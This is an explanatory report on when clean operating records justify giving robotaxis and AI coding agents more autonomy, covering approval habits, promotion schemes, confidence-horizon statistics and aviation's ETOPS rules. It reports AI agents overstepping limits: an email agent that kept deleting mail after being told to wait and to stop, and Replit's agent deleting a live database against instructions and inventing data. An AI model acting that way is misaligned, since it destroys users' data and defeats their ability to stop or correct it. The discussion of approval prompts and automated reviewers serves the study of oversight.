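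Most of these miles also had a person in the cab. Soon after the launch, Paccar, the truck's manufacturer, asked Aurora to put an observer in the driver's seat. Aurora agreed but said the observer would not operate the truck. If the observers never intervened, the miles count as driverless for statistical purposes. The claim would be stronger if Aurora published how often, if ever, they intervened.

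Judging by the documents, Aurora's formal basis for expanding was its safety case, although the expansions closely followed its clean miles and the company advertised both together. The clean miles seem to have mainly reassured customers and investors, who may well have taken them for stronger evidence than they were.

### Tesla's safety monitors

When Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, each car carried an employee, usually in the passenger seat, who could stop the car. In January 2026, its chief executive, Elon Musk, announced the first rides without an employee on board. He gave no mileage or incident rate in the announcement. Tesla's head of AI said the company would add a few of these cars to a fleet in which most still carried an employee, then increase their share.

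Compton reported a claim of more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents". Tesla could collect those miles only by removing monitors, so the record can't have been a reason for removing the first ones. At most it could support further expansion. If "notable" includes every injury crash, the upper bound on the injury-crash rate is about 8 per million miles, roughly twice Waymo's benchmark for human drivers, and cars only as safe as human drivers would have had a 24% chance of the same result.

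The evidence available in January came from cars with monitors, and it included several crashes that Tesla had reported to the federal government. Even a perfect record would have reflected the performance of the car and the monitor together. Critics who accuse Tesla of removing the monitors because of a period without crashes are therefore making an inference, and it may be too generous, because Tesla had not shown publicly that there was such a period. Starting with a few cars did limit the harm a wrong decision could do in the first weeks.

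## How AI agents are given more authority after trouble-free use

A robotaxi company in California has to amend its permit before it adds freeways to its service, but a developer can let GitHub's Copilot assistant run every command unreviewed by typing /yolo into a chat box. GitHub (2026) added /yolo in the February release and suggested using it with a sandbox. A month later, GitHub (2026) let users choose a permission level for each session. At the Autopilot level, agents approve their own actions and keep working until the task is complete.

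An agent's scope can also grow while its approval setting stays the same. An administrator may connect the agent to the company's email, or give it a password that opens the live database as well as the test copy. A company may move a pilot project from sample data to real customers. Each of these changes can take a few minutes, and often nobody runs a new test first. According to AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, most teams pick either full or read-only access.

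### What users do as they gain experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the most detailed public data on approvals. It drew on millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. Some came from agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models, where the researchers could see only individual actions. The rest came from Claude Code, the company's own coding agent, where they could follow whole sessions.

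Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of *turns* (the stretches of work between one human message and the next), compared with 5% for new users.

Anthropic concludes that experienced users who stop approving each step in advance may still oversee the agent by watching it, ready to step in. The Decoder was more skeptical, concluding from the same figures that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

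People's reasons for interrupting agents partly support the skeptics. The most common reason, at 32% of interruptions, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. These are good reasons to watch an agent, but few seem aimed at preventing a disaster. A person is also unlikely to interrupt in time to stop a command that deletes a table in under a second.

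Anthropic offers other explanations for both trends. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Claude Code also starts everyone on manual approval, so some people may be slow to change a setting they never wanted. The approval figures cover only accounts opened after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study appeared in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to automate from the start, and people who lost work early may have quit. The doubling therefore doesn't show that a typical user's habits changed that much.

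Newer figures suggest that many people hardly use the approval step. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts. Nearly half of active command-line users have written standing approvals for some shell commands, and many of these approvals cover any Python program, which in practice lets the agent do almost anything.

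Most commands are harmless, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, so they can say no to something they can readily judge.

OpenAI sees similar habits among its own staff. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) found that a sizable minority let the company's coding agent, Codex, run every command that begins with "python". The paper also describes users who get tired of approval prompts and switch to full access. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the number of individual Codex users who are not developers has grown to 137 times its August 2025 level. These users are presumably less able to tell a dangerous command from a safe one.

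Agents get the least supervision on their longest runs. In *AI Agent Autonomy*, jellyfishresearch analyzed Claude Code records from companies that use its software and found low supervision in 9% of ordinary turns but 83% of the longest 0.1%. This difference comes partly from how a turn is defined, since it ends when the human next types something. Still, an agent can do a lot in an hour and a half without human input.

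### What record people go by

People who widen an agent's permissions usually rely on their impression of how it has performed so far rather than on a systematic record of its use. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 57% were more likely to grant one if they trusted the tool or its vendor from experience or reputation. The survey did not measure how much experience that trust required.

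Besides their experience with an agent, people consider what it will do and where it will run. Nearly everyone in the survey was more willing to let an agent read than write, 82% were more willing to let it work in an isolated environment, and 69% were less willing to let it delete files. These limits are sensible when an agent's failure rate is unknown, because they reduce the damage it can do.

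An agent's autonomy seems to depend more on the developer than on the task. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that the autonomy they gave their agents varied much more between developers than between kinds of work. If developers set autonomy by an agent's record on each kind of task, it would probably vary more between tasks. Some of the variation between developers may be justified, because they use different agents on different projects.

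Even a user who kept count would have to decide whether to count sessions, turns or actions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, reports that a typical session has about four turns, with roughly ten actions in each. A thousand sessions without an observed incident therefore contain about 4,000 turns or 40,000 actions. The 95% upper bound on the incident rate is 0.3% per session or 0.0075% per action. The per-action figure is 40 times lower, although both are based on the same evidence.

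Most of the 40,000 actions couldn't have done lasting harm. In Anthropic's data on customers' agents, only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If the same share applied here, the record would contain 320 irreversible actions, and the upper bound on the chance that a given irreversible action goes badly wrong would be about 0.9%. This bound is more relevant to someone who is about to stop approving such actions.

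Exposure per session also changes as people learn. By Anthropic's ratings, a novice's prompt sets off about five actions and an expert's about 12. Someone who has become an expert at a task and uses their first 100 sessions to plan the next 100 may face more than twice the exposure they expect.

### A dangerous command among the routine ones

Anthropic tested how often human reviewers catch a dangerous command. It hired 1,053 professional testers, who believed they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no effect. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

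Testers also seemed to get worse with practice. Early in a session, they blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands, but after 50 or more prompts they blocked only about 5%. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest, so repetition may not have caused the drop. The testers had no code of their own at stake, and people probably take more care with their employer's database. Anthropic also had a product to promote, an automatic reviewer called auto mode, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

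If real reviewers are anywhere near this bad, removing them adds less risk than one might think. If the engineer who supervised the hypothetical coding agent would have caught only 13.6% of its destructive commands, the upper bound for the agent alone would be 0.35%, compared with 0.3% for the agent and engineer together. If the engineer would have caught 90%, the bound for the agent alone would be 3%. The company could plant a few destructive commands to find out what share its engineer catches.

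Wu and colleagues found that even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Code review can't make up for this, because a command that deletes a file or reads a password may leave no trace in the code.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several Claude Code plans in August 2026. In auto mode, a second model judges each action that the user would otherwise have to approve. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, describe a similar default for new users of the coding tool Cursor. Such changes give many agents more authority at once, but none of the companies justified them by the absence of incidents alone. Gomes and McPeak made up dangerous cases to test on because the worst ones are too rare in normal use, and Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI did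 the same for the same reason.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those run with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The comparison is useful because it counts actual harm, but it doesn't give a rate for all sessions. If the systems flag auto-mode sessions more readily, the flagged ones will include a larger share of harmless cases, which will lower the auto-mode percentage.

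### Why experience misleads

Suppose an agent destroys data in 1 of every 1,000 sessions on average. Someone who has run 750 sessions has a 47% chance of never having seen it happen, and after 1,000 sessions the chance is still 37%. That 37% figure holds for any harm with a 1-in-n chance per trial after n trials, as long as n is large. If 100,000 people each ran 750 sessions, there would be about 75,000 losses, but about 47,000 of those people would not have had one.

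Psychologists have studied how people respond to rare losses when they learn the odds from experience. Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev (2004) had participants choose between losing 3 points for certain and a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. The gamble was chosen by 36% of people who saw the odds written down and 72% of those who had to learn them by drawing as many sample outcomes as they liked. Those who sampled typically stopped after about 15 draws across the two options. Someone who draws seven times from the gamble has a 48% chance of never seeing the loss.

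Researchers then disagreed about whether people underweight rare events they have experienced or don't encounter them. Rakow, Demes and Newell (2008) found that the difference largely disappeared when both groups had the same information. A later review by Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), covering more than 70,000 choices, found that small samples were the largest cause of the gap, but that some of it remained without them. For someone with a coding agent, the small sample matters most. They can correct for it by reading about other people's sessions, but not by thinking harder about their own 750.

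Dillon and Tinsley (2008) found that people often treat near misses as successes, although near misses are more common than disasters and so ought to help people judge risk. In one experiment, participants rated the manager of a space mission about as highly when luck had saved the mission as when it had gone smoothly, and much lower when it had failed. In another, participants were more willing to drive a simulated Mars rover through a dust storm if they knew that it had come through earlier storms unharmed.

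The effect depends on how people see the near miss. In later experiments, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that a near miss made people more cautious if it looked like a disaster that almost happened. For example, an agent might try to delete the customer table and fail only because its password has expired. Engineers are more likely to act on this if the log describes it as an attempt to delete the customer table rather than as a failed command.

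People also watch reliable machines less closely. In an experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automated system monitored the engines. They noticed only about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, but about 80% when it alternated between high and low reliability. They did well in both cases when monitoring the engines was their only task. Moray and Inagaki (2000) objected that missing a failure does not by itself prove complacency, because someone who checks each instrument exactly as often as its record warrants will still miss some failures.

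People searching for a target are more likely to miss it when it is rare. In a study by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), people searching images for a tool missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) did not find this effect when people could take back a hasty answer, which suggested that the misses came more from responding too quickly than from failing to see the target. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that in harder searches, such as X-rays of luggage, people still missed many rare targets even when they could correct their answers. A user who approves a deletion by an AI agent usually cannot take back the approval.

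Something similar may be happening to people who review agents' code. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes that agents had submitted to public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second, and comments per review fell by 22% between people's earliest and latest reviews. Approvals of human-written code in those projects fell over roughly the same months, so the reviewers hadn't just become more lenient in general.

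Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust, because reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would approve more changes but inspect them as thoroughly as before. This argument is plausible but not conclusive. Reviewers have less to comment on when the code is better, and those who approve a change usually have fewer comments than those who send it back. All the agents were updated during the study, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of whether the code improved. Also, 28% of the reviewers became less likely to approve changes.

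Users who know about other people's accidents aren't reliably more careful. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who were aware of security or privacy incidents or worrying practices approved actions without looking closely more often than those who weren't. Perhaps heavy users hear about more incidents and also have more approval prompts to get through.

### An inbox, a database and 290 damaged file systems

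The clearest documented case of trouble-free use leading to harm is a small one. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directed alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. Yue asked it to suggest which emails in an inbox to archive or delete, but to do nothing without permission. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox.

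The real inbox was much bigger. The conversation became too long for the model to handle at once, so the software condensed the earlier part and lost Yue's instruction to wait. The agent then started deleting mail. Yue told it to stop from a phone, but it kept going, and Yue had to run to the computer to shut it down. Yue wrote on X that the weeks of success on the test inbox had led to overconfidence.

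The weeks of testing could not have revealed the failure, because the test inbox was never large enough to make the software condense the conversation. Another year with that inbox would have been just as free of incidents. A trial on a full-size copy of the real inbox would probably have revealed the problem in an afternoon. The agent had also been able to delete mail all along, since only an instruction in the conversation kept it from doing so.

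Replit's coding agent had already shown problems before it deleted a live database in July 2025, although people often cite the incident as an example of harm after trouble-free use. Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur who was using the agent to build an app, had complained in public that it invented data and made changes nobody had asked for. The agent deleted the database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, after Lemkin had told it to make no more changes. It could reach the database because Replit did not yet separate development and live data by default, and Lemkin had no easy way to remove its access. Replit then made that separation the default.

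*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that human review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt gave the user too little information to judge. For example, a prompt may show a harmless-looking command that runs a script, but not what the script does.

The reports can't establish that automatic approval causes harm. The 80 cases are 28% of the total, and a quarter of Claude Code sessions start with approvals switched off. The two figures come from different groups of users, but they are close enough that automatic approval may make little difference. The reports also don't show how many of the 80 users had first had a long run without trouble. Someone who trusts an agent after a few good weeks and never regrets it has no reason to file a report.

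### Rules for promoting an agent

Some organizations have written down what an agent must do to get more authority. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026) names its levels of authority after job titles. An Intern can only read, a Junior recommends actions for a human to approve, a Senior acts and then notifies someone, and a Principal works alone within its domain. AWS places agents in one of four tiers based on a score for their last 50 actions.

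*Progressive Trust (PT) for Agentic AI Governance Systems* (Sato, 2026) is a proposed internet standard whose draft expired in November 2026. Its leading example is an agent that has completed 200 sessions over three months. Two newsletter writers propose simpler rules. *Trust score architecture*, by poojithamarreddy, calls for a trust score above 85% over 60 days, among other conditions. *Earned, Not Configured*, by shyanming, calls for consecutive clean runs but doesn't specify how many.

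The table gives the 95% upper bound that each threshold would support if the agent had no incidents, any incident would have been noticed, and the trials were independent.

| Scheme | Record before promotion | Upper bound on incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance, Intern to Junior | 2 weeks | 1.5 a week |
| Cloud Security Alliance, Junior to Senior | 4 weeks | 0.75 a week |
| Cloud Security Alliance, Senior to Principal | 8 weeks | 0.38 a week, or about 20 a year |
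| poojithamarreddy | 60 days | About 18 a year |
| AWS | 50 actions | 5.8% of actions |
| Sato's example | 200 sessions | 1.5% of sessions |

None of these records would by itself justify letting an agent work alone on anything important. Eight weeks without a critical incident are consistent with an underlying rate of about one every 19 days.

The weeks are also hard to compare between agents because the Cloud Security Alliance sets no minimum number of tasks. An agent that acts ten times a week would become eligible after 80 actions, when the upper bound on its incident rate would be 3.7% per action. For an agent that acts 10,000 times a week, the bound would be 0.004%.

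The first six weeks provide almost no evidence about how the agent will act by itself, because an Intern can't change anything and a Junior acts only with approval. The eight weeks as a Senior are the first in which the agent's own decisions could do damage.

To become a Senior, an agent also needs humans to accept more than 95% of its recommendations. This may be the weakest requirement, because an agent can meet it when its supervisors approve recommendations without checking them. Suppose 2% of a Junior's recommendations are dangerous and its supervisors catch 13.6% of those, the same share that Anthropic's testers caught. If they accept everything else, the agent's acceptance rate is 99.7%. Salerno and colleagues found that a third of their respondents had become less careful about permission requests over time, and they advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference.

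Weeks without incidents are only part of one of the scheme's five gates. To become a Principal, an agent must also show accuracy above 99%, pass penetration and adversarial tests, and get approval from its technical and business owners, the security team and a risk committee. Any significant incident leads to automatic demotion. In a scheme like this, a clean record is necessary for promotion but not sufficient.

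AWS's 50 actions are a short record. A coding agent that takes ten actions per prompt would get through them in five prompts. An agent that does something destructive in 1 of every 100 actions has a 61% chance of 50 clean ones. AWS requires the score to stay above the threshold for the entire window, which could mean 50 successive scores, covering 99 actions, but that would lower the upper bound on the incident rate only to 3%. A short window makes the score drop quickly when an agent gets worse, but it also makes incidents drop out of the score quickly. At 1,000 actions a day, an incident would drop out after 72 minutes.

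The rest of AWS's design makes up for much of this. Safety has its own minimum score, so an agent can't offset a dangerous action by being fast and accurate. If safety counted only toward the overall score, where its weight is 20%, one completely unsafe action in 50 might lower the agent's score by less than half a point out of 100. The system also plants test cases in live traffic and reruns its tests, including attacks, whenever someone changes the agent's prompt, configuration or tools. A single unauthorized action during those attacks blocks the release. These tests check for failures that probably wouldn't occur in 50 ordinary actions.

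Sato's proposal scores an agent on whether its confidence is accurate, whether it asks for help at the right moments, whether it reaches its goals, how often it has to reverse its own decisions, and how it responds to a refusal. Scores decline while an agent is idle, and only a human can raise its authority. These are good leading indicators, but none of them measures harm directly. An agent that permanently deletes a customer's archive might lose no points for reversing a decision, because the deletion can't be undone.

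Developers want more than a good record. When Wu and colleagues asked what would make them grant an agent more autonomy, more than half of the responses called for agents whose actions are limited, visible or reversible. shyanming's rule reflects some of this. Each type of action earns autonomy separately, and company policy sets a ceiling that no record can raise. Without a ceiling, shyanming warns, people may respond to a month without incidents by delegating something they never should have. The rule doesn't say how many clean runs are needed. Supporting an incident rate below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000, which is feasible for formatting code. Few companies will ever delete their backups 3,000 times, so company policy has to set the limit for that kind of action.

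## Matching the size of each expansion to the evidence

Most promotion rules for agents specify how long a clean record has to be, but not how much further operation it can justify. An agent that reaches the top level after eight weeks might do a hundred runs the following month, or a million. Bishop and colleagues make the strongest case for expanding on a clean record because they calculate this amount. They work out how much more a system can operate before the chance of an incident passes a chosen limit, such as 5%, and call this the *confidence horizon*. They do not try to prove that the system will be safe enough for its whole life.

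This claim is much smaller, but it is often the one an operator needs. A company that will review its decision in a month needs to know about that month rather than the next 275 million miles.

### How far ahead a clean record reaches

The calculation starts from the operator's prior confidence, P, that the system has no dangerous fault, meaning that its incident rate is exactly zero. With probability 1 − P it does have such a fault, which causes an incident with some unknown probability q on each run. After n clean runs, the chance that the next m runs will also be clean is

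[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(n + m)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^n]

*Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) calculates the chance of m further clean runs after n clean runs by dividing the chance of n + m clean runs by the chance of n clean runs. Since nobody knows q, the paper uses whichever value gives the lowest result.

Suppose the hypothetical coding agent's company was 92% confident before the first run that the agent had no dangerous fault. The agent has done 1,000 clean runs, and the company wants to know about the next 5,000. Here are three faults the agent might have:

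| How often the fault strikes | Chance of 1,000 clean runs despite the fault | Chance that the agent has the fault, given the record | Chance of an incident in the next 5,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 runs | 0.004% | 0.0004% | 0.0004% |
| 1 in 2,700 runs | 69% | 5.7% | 4.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 runs | 99% | 7.9% | 0.4% |

A fault that occurs once in 100 runs would almost certainly have appeared already, while one that occurs once in 100,000 runs probably won't appear in the next 5,000. The chance of an incident in those 5,000 runs is highest for a fault that occurs about once in 2,700, and it is still below 5%. The company can therefore be 95% confident that the next 5,000 runs, five times as many as it has already completed, will be free of incidents. Only the ratio matters, so with the same prior confidence, a million miles without an incident would justify 95% confidence in another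 five million.

For the next 1,000 runs, the worst case is a fault that occurs about once in 1,400 runs. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) makes the general point that different predictions have different worst-case priors, so an operator has to redo the calculation whenever the number of future runs changes.

Bishop and colleagues list how much prior confidence each horizon requires:

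| Further operation, as a multiple of the past | For 90% confidence | For 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| 0.5 | 52% | 72% | 93% |
| 1 | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 5 | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 100 | 89% | 95% | 99% |

To be 95% confident that an equal amount of further operation will be free of incidents, the company needs a prior of 82%. The clean record matters in that case because it cuts the chance of an incident from as much as 18% to 5%. In the example with 92%, the company already had at least 92% confidence in any amount of operation, and the record added only three points. When the planned operation is 100 times as long as the past record, nearly all the confidence has to come from earlier evidence, as Bishop and colleagues acknowledge.

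Someone with only a uniform prior can be 95% confident of avoiding an incident over about one-twentieth of the past exposure. After 1,000 clean runs, that is 52 more runs instead of 5,000. By Strigini and Povyakalo's formula, a prior confidence of just 12% that the agent has no dangerous fault would support the same 52. If two people look at the same record and propose next steps that differ by a factor of 100, the whole difference may therefore come from what they knew before the first run.

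### How growth uses up the horizon

The horizon is measured in amount of operation, so a larger fleet reaches it sooner. If the fleet stays the same size and the multiple is five, two months without an observed incident cover the next ten months.

Now suppose that a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate, starting from none. The fleet's total operation then grows with the square of the time. If k is the multiple, the total at the end of the horizon is k + 1 times the total so far, and reaching it takes √(k + 1) times as long. The time remaining is therefore

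(√(k + 1) − 1) × the time so far

With k = 5, a clean year covers about another 17 months instead of five years. With k = 1, it covers five months. These figures hold for any constant production rate.

In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, a company runs five vehicles on a restricted site for 24 months, for a total of 120 vehicle-months of clean operation. With k = 5, the horizon is five times that, or 600 vehicle-months. The original five vehicles would take ten years to use that up, but the company starts adding ten vehicles a month. After h months, the original vehicles have used 5h vehicle-months and the new ones about 5h². The total reaches 600 in a little over ten months.

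The company can reduce the drop by growing in two steps. If it adds three vehicles a month for the first year and ten a month after that, the horizon never falls below 15.4 months. That leaves more time to notice a problem and decide how to respond.

An agent's workload can grow much faster than a factory's output. At 100,000 runs a month, the coding agent would use up a horizon of 5,000 runs in 36 hours. Its operator should therefore set the length of each stage in runs rather than weeks.

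### Where the prior confidence comes from

A rate of exactly zero is plausible only for simple systems. Bishop and colleagues are thinking of machines like a self-moving crane in a factory, where a simple safety monitor might catch every danger. They don't expect a zero rate for a car in ordinary traffic, and it would be just as implausible for a language model with a password to a live database.

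For such systems, the operator can replace "zero" with a rate too low to matter over the next stage. In Bishop and colleagues' example, a decision-maker is 80% confident that a car has at most one accident per 100 million kilometers and wants 90% confidence in each stage, so each stage can include up to three times all the accident-free driving so far. One test car drives for a month, then three cars for a month, then nine. Those 13 vehicle-months support another 39, or 4.3 months for nine cars. At 10,000 kilometers per car per month, this works for about the first 100 vehicle-months, over which the tolerated accident rate adds only about 1% to the risk. After that, the company needs stronger evidence of a low rate than accident-free driving alone can provide.

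Strigini and Povyakalo suggest basing the prior on the share of faults that a verification method is known to catch, as well as on the record of similar systems. They are wary of expert judgment. People estimate probabilities well when they get quick, frequent feedback, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do, but few software experts see enough system failures to learn this way.

Most of the estimated risk can come from doubt about the prior. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini consider an assessor who is 99% sure that a system's chance of an accident is at most 1 in a billion per use. If the assessor is wrong, the chance could be 1 in 1,000. The overall chance could then be 1 in 100,000, nearly all of it from the 1% doubt. Tightening the claim to 1 in a trillion would barely change the result, so early on, looking for mistakes in the safety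 argument is more useful than aiming for a lower number.

Aircraft certification may already depend on similar reasoning. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, note that a new airliner might make 1,000 test flights, while all aircraft of its type might eventually make 100 million or more. The test flights can't justify confidence in that many flights. But regulators initially need confidence only in the first six months, when few aircraft will be flying, and each period without incidents supports confidence in the next, larger one. Rushby and colleagues offered this as a theory and proposed asking certifiers whether they found it plausible.

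The method depends on conditions that an operator can easily break as it grows. The system must stay the same, or change only in ways that demonstrably don't make it worse. Future use must resemble past use, and trials must be close to independent. People must also notice and record incidents. If they catch only half, 1,000 runs without a recorded incident count as 500, and the horizon is half as long.

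A single incident proves that the rate is not zero, so it removes the confidence that the method provides. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable early on, when an accident would be a strong warning. Losing all confidence after one accident makes less sense for a large fleet, because even a safe one eventually has accidents. A fleet that meets a target of one serious accident per 100 million kilometers has about a 10% chance of having one in its first 10 million.

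### Twin-engine flights across oceans

Aviation regulators have expanded permissions in stages for decades without relying on an absence of crashes. American rules generally limited twin-engine airliners to routes within 60 minutes of a suitable airport, measured at the aircraft's speed on one engine. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first relaxed this limit in 1977, to 75 minutes in the Caribbean. It later allowed longer limits under a program called ETOPS, now short for *extended operations*.

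The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) describes the stages, and the FAA's *Appendix K* gives the thresholds. The last column of the table assumes that the two engines fail independently.

| Longest diversion | Year introduced | Maximum shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Shutdowns this allows in 250,000 engine-hours | Chance of losing both engines, per hour at the farthest point |
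|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 1985 | 0.05 | 12 | 1 in 100 million |
| 180 minutes | 1988 | 0.02 | 5 | 1 in 420 million |
| 240 minutes | 2007 | 0.01 | 2 | 1 in 1.25 billion |

At 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, the chance that either engine shuts down in a given hour is 4 in 100,000. The chance that the other then fails during a three-hour diversion is 6 in 100,000. Multiplying the two gives 2.4 in a billion. The FAA normally wanted at least 250,000 engine-hours of service from the worldwide fleet, or 125,000 hours of flight, before it approved a combination of aircraft and engine. If no aircraft had lost both engines in that time, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 2.4 in 100,000 per hour, 10,000 times higher.

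Engine shutdowns were much more informative than the absence of crashes because they were common enough to count and everyone understood how two of them could bring down an aircraft. Manufacturers had to investigate the shutdowns and correct the causes where they could. Airlines needed a year's experience with the aircraft before flying 120-minute routes, and another year on those routes before flying 180-minute ones, although the FAA could shorten both periods. The FAA reports that shutdown rates fell to 0.01 or lower, half the rate it had once thought achievable.

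The weak point is the assumption that the engines fail independently, because both use the same fuel supply. In 2001, a twin-engine airliner lost both engines over the eastern Atlantic and had to land without power after its crew failed to recognize a fuel leak. A low engine shutdown rate could not rule out such a failure, and the 2007 rule requires a low-fuel alert as well as reliable engines.

An aircraft can get ETOPS approval without a long service record. For the Boeing 777, the FAA introduced a route based on ground and flight tests, along with evidence that the manufacturer had removed the flaws of its earlier aircraft. A third route combines most of those tests with at least 15,000 engine-hours of service.

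The rules for reversing an approval also allow for chance. According to training material from ARSA (2024), a trade association for aircraft repair stations, manufacturers have to keep the worldwide rate within the limits after approval. A small airline can exceed them through bad luck. Ten twin-engine aircraft each flying ten hours a day accumulate 73,000 engine-hours a year, so a single shutdown gives a rate of 0.014 per 1,000 engine-hours and would keep the airline above 0.01 for a full year. The FAA therefore doesn't revoke an airline's approval for a high rate alone. It looks for a common cause, and may shorten the permitted diversion or withdraw approval if the airline doesn't fix the problem.

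### Leading indicators for cars and agents

An engine shutdown is a leading indicator, a more frequent event that helps anticipate a rare one. Near misses, hard braking and human takeovers could serve as leading indicators for cars, but none is as clearly linked to serious harm as an engine shutdown is to losing both engines.

Even identifying a near miss is difficult. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) distinguishes ordinary encounters between road users from *conflicts*, which come close to a collision, and reserves "near miss" for conflicts severe enough to need a safety review. Many sensor systems can log encounters, but far fewer track vehicles precisely enough to identify near misses credibly.

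Hard braking is easier to record. *From Lagging to Leading* (2026) uses data from connected vehicles to validate hard braking as an indicator of crash risk on individual stretches of road. That could help a robotaxi company choose where to test. The finding doesn't show that new software is safer if it brakes hard less often, because a car that fails to see a cyclist may not brake at all.

Suppose a company's fleet brakes hard 2,000 times for every injury crash, and a software update halves the hard braking. If the ratio stays the same, injury crashes will also halve. But if the new software brakes less because it detects people later, there might be an injury crash for every 500 hard stops, and injury crashes would double. To validate hard braking as an indicator of crash risk, the company would have to show that versions with less of it had fewer injury crashes, over enough updates to rule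 out luck. It would also need a reason to think that the next update won't change the ratio.

Disengagements have the same problem. Zhao and colleagues accept that many of them are near misses and worth studying. Some disengagements happen because the car detects its own failure, and others because the driver takes over when the car has detected nothing. The count therefore depends on the car's self-monitoring and the driver's alertness as well as on how well the car drives. A downward trend in the count also can't rule out that the latest update made the car worse.

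Zhao and colleagues think an operator could use the trend to form a prior, then test that prior with clean operation. The log would first have to exclude needless takeovers and include dangers that nobody noticed. The forecasts would also need a good track record at high confidence levels. By the rule of three, showing that at most 1% of a model's "99% confident" forecasts are wrong takes about 300 correct ones in a row. Their Waymo data covered 51 months, and 51 correct monthly forecasts would only show that at most 5.7% are wrong.

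For agents, a promising indicator is the number of blocked commands that destroy data when the operator runs them on a copy of the database. To validate this indicator, the operator could run several versions of the agent on copies without the filter and check whether the versions with higher counts also destroy more data.

### What waiting costs

More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016, so keeping a safer car off the road also leads to deaths. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) uses a model by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves to compare introducing autonomous vehicles earlier and later.

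In Kalra and Groves's early scenario, people can buy self-driving cars from 2020 that are 10% safer than the average human driver. The cars become about 90% safer by 2035 and account for 80% of miles driven after 40 years. In the late scenario, regulators wait until 2040 for cars that are nearly perfect, and these reach 80% of miles driven in 30 years. By 2070 the early cars have saved 1.1 million lives and the late ones 580,000, an average difference of 26,000 lives for each year of delay. Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios with different assumptions, and early introduction saved more lives over the long term in all of them.

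The result depends heavily on the assumption that the cars improve as they drive more. If most of the improvement could come from simulation and supervised driving, waiting would lead to fewer deaths than the model predicts. The model also assumes that the first cars are 10% safer, which nobody could have known from their record. RAND had earlier found that demonstrating even a 20% lower death rate takes about 5 billion miles of driving. RAND acknowledges that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had become safer than a human driver.

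Kalra also warned that a backlash after one bad crash could halt the whole industry, and thought the right time to introduce the cars was probably somewhere between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect." (Kalra's spouse was president of the robotics company Nuro and had worked on Google's cars. RAND disclosed this and said that it had no influence on the research.)

These objections weaken the case for selling unproven cars to everyone, but not the case for expanding in stages. Where good evidence already exists, delay does measurable harm. Waymo reports 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers on comparable streets. If human drivers took over the 50 million miles its cars drive in a quarter, we would expect about 155 more injury crashes. There is no such figure for freeways, so a small freeway trial is more useful than either a long wait or a full launch.

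### A decision for the coding agent

The hypothetical company wants to let the agent run commands without approval and increase the agent's work to 10,000 runs a month. It first estimates that, once it moves the backups out of the agent's reach, a loss of live data would cost about $20,000 in repairs and compensation. It sets a harm budget of $1,000 in expected losses for the next stage, so it can accept a 5% chance of a loss if it stops the agent after the first one.

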